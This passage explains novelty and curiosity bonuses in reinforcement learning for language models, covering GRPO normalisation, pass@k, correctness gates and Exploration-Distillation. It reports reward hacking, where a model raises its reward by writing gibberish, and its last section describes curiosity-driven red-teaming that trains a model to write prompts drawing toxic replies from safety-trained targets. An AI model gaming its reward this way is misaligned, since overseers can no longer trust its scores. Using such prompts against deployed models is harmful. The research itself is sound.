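task reward × total distance to the other sampled actions

A failed action with a task reward of zero earns nothing, however unusual it is, so the agent can't earn reward through diversity alone. For the same reason, this reward gives no guidance before the first success, when a novelty bonus is most useful.

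A reward for difference can also work without a strict constraint if it compares policies with one another. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small group of policies with PPO and adjusts each policy's reward based on what the others do. On tasks with image input, the policies performed about as well as ordinary PPO and were much more diverse. Many evolutionary methods require too much computation for networks of that size, so this approach may be more practical for large policies.

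## Do novelty rewards help in training language models?

Many mathematics problems have several valid solutions, but training gives a language model the same reward for each, so the model can end up using only the one it already produces most often. Researchers have added novelty bonuses to counter this, with mixed results. Adding a bonus directly to the model's reward raised accuracy by a few points in some studies and slightly lowered it in another. In the study where it lowered accuracy, accuracy improved when a separate model received the bonus and the final model learned from that model's best answers.

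### How training narrows a model's solutions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes an answer and a program checks it, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this in standard reinforcement learning terms in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. The reward usually comes only at the end.

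Two of the standard novelty bonuses don't work for language models. The current text and the next token completely determine the next state, so a forward model has nothing to learn and its error is zero. Exact counts fail because almost every long answer is a new string.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

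advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Suppose a model uses method A with probability 0.3, method B with probability 0.1, and a method that always fails the rest of the time. A and B always work, so they get the same advantage, but A is sampled three times as often and is therefore reinforced three times as much in total. Now suppose training has raised A's probability to 0.85, with B at 0.10. In a simple model with one adjustable score per method, the average update now makes B less likely even though it always works, because some of the probability A gains is taken from B.

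Punjwani and Goldblum measured a small effect of this kind in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, published in October 2026. They grouped a model's answers by approach and divided the number of groups by the number of answers. The ratio was 0.100 for the original model, 0.096 after RLVR and 0.091 after four times as much RLVR. In the same runs, the entropy of its token choices rose from 0.237 to 0.265, so the model varied its tokens more while using slightly fewer approaches.

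### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Both are averages over the problems in a test.

Suppose a test has two problems. Model X always solves one and never solves the other, while model Y solves each on 40 per cent of attempts. X has the higher pass@1, at 50 per cent compared with 40 for Y. With four attempts at each problem, X still scores 50 per cent, but Y scores 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent.

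Researchers usually sample n answers per problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

If RLVR only makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve, pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k does not. Punjwani and Goldblum cite one study in which the original models overtook their RLVR-trained versions at large k, and another in which long training increased the number of problems the model could solve. In their own runs on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.2 points and pass@64 by 0.8.

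Pass@k is only indirect evidence of diversity, because a model with one reliable method can score highly and a lucky guess counts as a success. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that some researchers train directly for pass@k instead of adding a novelty bonus.

### What can count as novel in text

Most of the bonuses use one of four measures.

| Measure | What gives a high score | Main weakness |
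|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the current policy | Tokens that the model itself gave a low probability | Odd wording can score as highly as a new method |
| Surprise under a frozen reference model | Tokens that were improbable before RLVR | The score doesn't fade as the new model learns |
| Hidden-state features | Internal activations unlike those for earlier answers | The activations change as the model trains |
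| Sentence embeddings | A meaning far from earlier answers, according to a separate network | One vector may not separate two long arguments |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, and several methods use the average itself as the score. A sentence embedding is a vector that a network computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

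In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried hashed counts of sentence embeddings. Most answers fell into the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts were a poor measure of how the reasoning differed.

In *ExTra*, by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), embeddings worked much better. The method compares each correct answer only with other answers to the same problem, including the six most recent correct ones, and uses exact similarities instead of cells:

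novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to a stored answer

Hu and colleagues tested three measures of novelty in the same system on six mathematics benchmarks. Rewarding the model's own surprise gave a pass@1 of 49.4 per cent and a pass@16 of 67.9. Rewarding unfamiliar four-token sequences gave 51.0 and 68.2, and rewarding novelty measured with embeddings gave 52.0 and 73.2. The embeddings' advantage is mainly in pass@16, which suggests that they do more than reward paraphrases. Using them added about 200 seconds to each training step.

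### How a bonus can pay for nonsense

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the bonus is half the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave each token it produced. A fluent answer might average 0.3 per token, so a correct one earns 1.15. A model that chooses evenly among 150,000 tokens averages 11.9, so its gibberish earns −1 + 5.95 = 4.95. This is the noisy television problem, except that the model itself generates the endless supply of unfamiliar text.

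The usual solution is a correctness gate, which pays the bonus only if the checker accepts the answer:

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · (1 if correct, otherwise 0)

The gibberish now earns −1 for any weight λ. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable without the gate, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage".

A checker that tests only the final answer doesn't test whether the text before it makes sense. Punjwani and Goldblum also measured how well the written reasoning supported the final answer. They found that models trained with the gated bonus typically did worse, though the difference was slight by the last round of training.

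The gate also leaves the model without a bonus on problems it never solves. For these, ExTra restarts from a partial answer whose tokens had low average entropy, because low entropy is weakly associated with later success. Used alone, restarting raised pass@1 from 47.1 to 48.0 but lowered pass@16 from 66.4 to 65.2, so it seems to have narrowed the search. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds solved examples of similar problems to the prompt. In a preliminary test, the model solved 15 to 20 per cent of the problems it had always failed when given these examples.

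In open-ended writing, no program can check correctness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) has a fixed copy of the model compare pairs of stories, and adds new judging criteria during training so that the model can't keep exploiting the same ones. On one writing benchmark, a model trained this way kept 93 per cent of its original entropy, compared with 73 per cent for one trained with fixed criteria. The method helped preserve variety without directly rewarding stories for being different.

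### What normalisation does to the bonus

GRPO's advantage formula can change the bonus in ways the designer didn't intend. Suppose a group has six answers to one problem. Three are correct and familiar, one is correct and unusual, and two are wrong. The table shows their advantages when the weight on novelty is 1.

| Answers | Reward | Novelty | Advantage without a bonus | Bonus added before normalisation | Bonus added after |
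|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three familiar correct answers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| One unusual correct answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.53 | 1.61 |
| Two wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.28 | −1.41 |

Adding the bonus before normalisation halves the advantage of the familiar correct answers, because the unusual correct answer's bonus raises both the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a weight of 5, the familiar answers' advantage would be about −0.09, so training would make them less likely. The gate gives every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one, but a correct answer's reward can still fall below the group mean.

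The distortion is worse when all six answers are correct. Suppose five have a novelty of 0.02 and one has 0.04. If the bonus is added first, the formula turns this tiny difference into advantages of −0.45 and 2.24. Reducing the bonus's weight hardly helps, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor.

Hu and colleagues therefore add the bonus after normalisation. In the all-correct group, the advantages are then only 0.02 and 0.04. On Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus alone raised average pass@1 from 47.1 to 51.1 and pass@16 from 66.4 to 70.6. Adding restarts from partial answers brought the scores to 52.0 and 73.2. The combined method's gains were smaller on a second model, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

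Performance still depends on the weight given to the bonus. With restarts in every run, pass@1 was 48.0 without the bonus, 48.2 at a weight of 0.5, 52.0 at 1 and 41.6 at 5. In the six-answer example, a weight of 5 would put the unusual correct answer 4.0 above the familiar correct ones, and those only 2.6 above the wrong ones.

XRPO also adds its bonus after normalisation, but caps it at a fraction of the answer's existing advantage. The cap prevents novelty from dominating, but it also means that a group in which every answer is correct gets no bonus, since the existing advantages are all zero. ExTra's bonus still works in such groups, where a model may be settling on one method.

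### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum argue that novelty can be a useful signal but shouldn't be part of the final model's reward. A language model starts with broad knowledge, and a reward for mathematics tests only a small part of it. If novelty pressure damages the rest, the reward neither detects the damage nor repairs it. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, separates the two jobs:

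1. An explorer, which starts as a copy of the original model, trains with a novelty bonus for correct answers.
2. A filter removes wrong answers, answers that exceed a length limit and answers that repeat themselves in loops. It keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A student, which starts as another copy of the original model, learns to imitate those answers.
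4. The student then trains with RLVR on correctness alone.

Both models are trained with DAPO, a version of GRPO that lets improbable tokens gain probability faster and skips groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

The bonus is an RND error computed from the explorer's hidden states, the network's activations as it processes text. The system takes these from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and averages each layer's activations over the answer. Each layer has its own predictor and target, and the bonus is the average of the three errors. Because the explorer keeps training, its hidden states can shift even for a familiar answer and raise the error.

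The table shows average scores for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Each trained model received 300 reinforcement learning updates unless noted. In a single round of Exploration-Distillation, the explorer received 200 of these and the student 100.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.42 | 73.82 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 |
| DAPO with four times as many updates | 47.28 | 76.24 |
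| DAPO with the RND bonus added directly | 45.08 | 74.43 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.81 | 83.04 |

The score of 48.93 comes from a student that never received a novelty bonus. When the trained model received the bonus directly, it scored 0.55 points lower than with plain DAPO. The direct bonus also lowered the score by 0.38 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.42 on a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, so the losses were small but consistent.

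#### More variety, but weaker general abilities

The direct bonus made the answers more varied. On one set of competition problems, it raised the share of distinct four-token sequences from 0.308 to 0.342 and the average number of different final answers per problem from 8.50 to 9.39. Each problem has only one correct final answer, so the additional ones were wrong.

The model with the direct bonus also scored below the original model on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and suspect that longer training would make them larger. The student model in Exploration-Distillation avoided these drops.

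#### The weight sweep

When the trained model received the bonus directly, its average accuracy over three runs was below plain DAPO's for weights from 0.25 to 2. In Exploration-Distillation, the student's accuracy was highest at an explorer weight of about 0.5, and it was also above DAPO's at several other weights. The next table shows the share of distinct four-token sequences in each model's answers.

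| Explorer's weight λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.403 | 0.346 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.357 |
| 0.75 | 0.478 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.283 |

The explorer's answers became more varied at every step, but the student's became less varied once the weight passed 0.75. At a weight of 2, the student's answers were less varied than those of a model trained with plain DAPO, which scored 0.308. The filter and the separate student therefore protect against some excess novelty, but the weight still needs tuning.

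#### Where the gain comes from

On one benchmark, the method needed both filtering and further training to beat DAPO. The full method scored 52.76, compared with 50.05 for DAPO. It scored 49.79 without the filter and 49.84 without the student's final RLVR stage.

The choice of novelty measure mattered less. Replacing RND with distance to recent answers gave a mean of 47.37, and replacing it with an elliptical bonus gave 48.06, both above DAPO's 45.63. The published tables include no run with the explorer's weight set to zero. Imitating short, correct answers from another copy of the model may help even without a novelty bonus, so the tables don't show how much of the 3.3-point gain came from novelty.

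Repeating the process gave the best results. Each new round started from the previous student, and several explorers could train at once, splitting the same total budget. The weight fell from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The final student used about nine different approaches in 64 answers per problem, compared with about six for DAPO (ratios of 0.143 and 0.096). This is more direct evidence of different solutions than pass@64, though it relies on another model to group answers by approach.

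### Curiosity from perplexity

Other studies got better results from adding a bonus directly. CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses the average of −log p under the current policy, which we can call B, and caps it:

r_total = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, α · B)

Here r is the correctness reward, ω is a weight that falls during training, α scales the bonus, and κ limits its size. Suppose wrong answers earn −1, ω and α are 1, and κ is 3. A wrong answer with B = 0.1 gets a total reward of −0.9, while one with B = 0.5 gets −0.67. Confident mistakes are therefore penalised more than uncertain ones, but the bonus can't make a wrong answer's total reward positive. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, their cap would be zero, so only correct answers could receive the bonus.

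On four mathematics benchmarks, Dai and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 48.2 with GRPO alone to 50.6 by adding a bonus whose weight, ω, started high and then dropped suddenly. Lowering ω along a smooth curve gave 49.7, lowering it linearly gave 48.7, and keeping it constant gave 48.2, the same as no bonus. Exploration-Distillation's direct comparison also kept the bonus's weight constant, which may help explain why the bonus didn't help there.

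With the bonus, the model's confidence also remained a better guide to whether an answer was right. In ordinary GRPO training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, whereas the model trained with the bonus stayed more confident in its correct answers on average.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for text on which several value estimates disagreed. They trained each estimate on a different sample of the same experience. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6, but with two it reached only 46.6.

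A perplexity bonus did not help in *SuS*, a small study of school mathematics by Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026). GRPO scored 12.1 per cent on pass@1 with and without the bonus. Their own method, which also compares representations of the problem and the answer, scored 14.2 per cent, a difference of about four problems on a test of only 200.

### Elliptical bonuses from hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, apply E3B's elliptical formula to a language model's hidden states to score how much each answer differs from earlier ones. They use this score to pick a varied subset of answers that a model has already written, and they also add it to the reward during training. The hidden states contain some of what the model learned from its original training data, so the method doesn't need a separate network to represent meaning.

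The elliptical version of Exploration-Distillation uses this idea but still relies on a separate student, so its result doesn't show whether an elliptical bonus would help a model that received it directly.

### Surprise under a frozen reference model

When a bonus is based on the current policy's surprise, training changes which answers earn it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) instead measure surprise with a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning. The bonus therefore keeps rewarding departures from the starting model, much as Zhang, Yu and Turk's method rewards departures from earlier policies.

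Their answers can be 25,000 tokens long, and most tokens are easy to predict. If two answers differ by 4 in −log p on 100 tokens, their averages over all 25,000 differ by only 0.016. The method therefore averages just the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer. It then compares correct answers to the same problem:

bonus = 0.1 · (answer's score − mean score) / standard deviation

The system limits the standardised score to between −2 and 2, so the bonus never exceeds 0.2 in either direction.

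Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. The model first learned from worked solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning, with or without the bonus. Pass@32 on 100 hard olympiad problems was 23.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, 29.0 per cent after it without the bonus, and 36.0 per cent with the bonus. The bonus barely changed pass@1, which was 2.8 per cent without it and 3.2 per cent with it.

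The gap of seven problems is uncertain. Both models solved the same 20 problems, only the model with the bonus solved another 16, and only the model without it solved another 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23 per cent of the time. The researchers also reported results from the checkpoint at which the novelty run did best in mathematics, which could raise its score.

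Results on other tests were mixed. Pass@32 rose from 75.4 to 76.7 on one set of competition problems and fell from 73.0 to 71.0 on an easier olympiad set. On the training puzzles, the same checkpoint did better on two types and worse on two, falling from 79.5 to 46.0 per cent on a bridge-building puzzle.

The study also tracked what training suppresses, using a classifier to label each passage of reasoning as, for example, calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or abandoning an approach. After reinforcement learning without a bonus, the model proposed 0.6 hypotheses per answer, down from 2.0, and abandoned 0.08 approaches, down from 0.41, while it calculated and checked more. With the bonus, it abandoned approaches as often as it had before training and proposed about 60 per cent as many hypotheses.

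This may explain part of the gain on hard problems, where the first approach often fails. On the 16 problems that only the novelty-trained model solved, the sequences that the researchers used as signs of recovery appeared in 3 of its 24 successful answers and 8 of 488 failed ones. They were much more common in successful answers, but most successes didn't contain one.

### Searching for novelty without training

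If the aim is a varied set of answers to one problem, the system can use novelty while generating them and leave the model unchanged. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, train a small network during generation to predict a language model's deep activations from its shallow ones. As in RND, a large error suggests unfamiliar text. The system converts the prediction into a second set of token probabilities, q, and combines these with the model's own probabilities, p:

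new probability ∝ p^(1 + β) / q^β

Suppose p gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while q gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 0.48 and 0.52, so the second token becomes more likely than the first. Answers generated at the same time share the small network, so once one answer has followed a line of reasoning, the others become less likely to follow it.

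Zeng and colleagues report better pass@k on mathematics, science and programming tests, with less than 5 per cent extra computing time. Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, it can't erode the model's general knowledge, but the model also doesn't learn from any better solutions the search finds.

### Agents that take many turns

A language model that acts in an environment can return to the same state, so its novelty bonus can resemble those used in games. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents often repeated invalid actions or walked back and forth between the same places. The researchers subtract 1/40 of the reward for success each time the agent receives an observation it has already seen in that episode.

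Penalizing repeated observations is close to giving a bonus for each new one. If every new observation earned 1 unit and repeats earned nothing, subtracting 1 from every step would leave only a penalty of 1 for each repeat. As with the offset in an energy bonus, the difference matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, because only the bonus can reward it for delaying the end.

Dupty and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The model succeeded on 94.0 per cent of the household tasks and 78.3 per cent of the shopping tasks. The best earlier method they list had published success rates of 90.6 and 67.1 per cent.

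The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from a shorter experiment in which two agents differed only in whether they received it. In rooms not used for training, the penalty cut the share of repeated observations from 61.8 to 36.6 per cent and raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the target object from 64.8 to 85.9 per cent. It also reduced invalid actions after the first from 10.12 to 5.09 per episode.

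The method detects repeats by looking for exact text matches. This works in ALFWorld because it describes the same situation in the same words. A clock on the screen would make every observation look new, as it did for NovelD in MiniHack.

### Red-teaming, where variety is the aim

In red-teaming, testers look for inputs that make a model behave badly so that its developers can fix the problem. They can automate this by training a second language model to write the inputs. If they reward this model only for causing bad behaviour, it may find one successful prompt and keep producing versions of it. A set of 300 successful prompts that use 30 different tricks reveals many more weaknesses than 900 that all use the same trick.

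In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues (2024) used novelty rewards to train a model to write prompts that elicit toxic replies from a target model. A classifier scores how toxic each reply is, and the prompt-writing model receives a larger reward when the score is higher. It also receives novelty bonuses when a prompt shares few word sequences with earlier prompts and when the prompt's sentence embedding is far from theirs. An entropy bonus encourages varied wording, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model helps keep the prompts readable.

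The resulting prompts were more varied than those from reinforcement learning without the novelty bonuses, and at least as effective at producing toxic replies. They also produced toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained extensively to avoid such replies.

Novelty bonuses suit this task better than mathematics, because the product is the whole collection of prompts. The testers can save every successful prompt, so it doesn't matter if the prompt-writing model later forgets how to produce it or becomes worse at other tasks. But the classifier may mistake a harmless reply for a toxic one, and a model rewarded for finding new ways to get a high score may find many such mistakes. The testers still need to check whether the prompts reveal real weaknesses.
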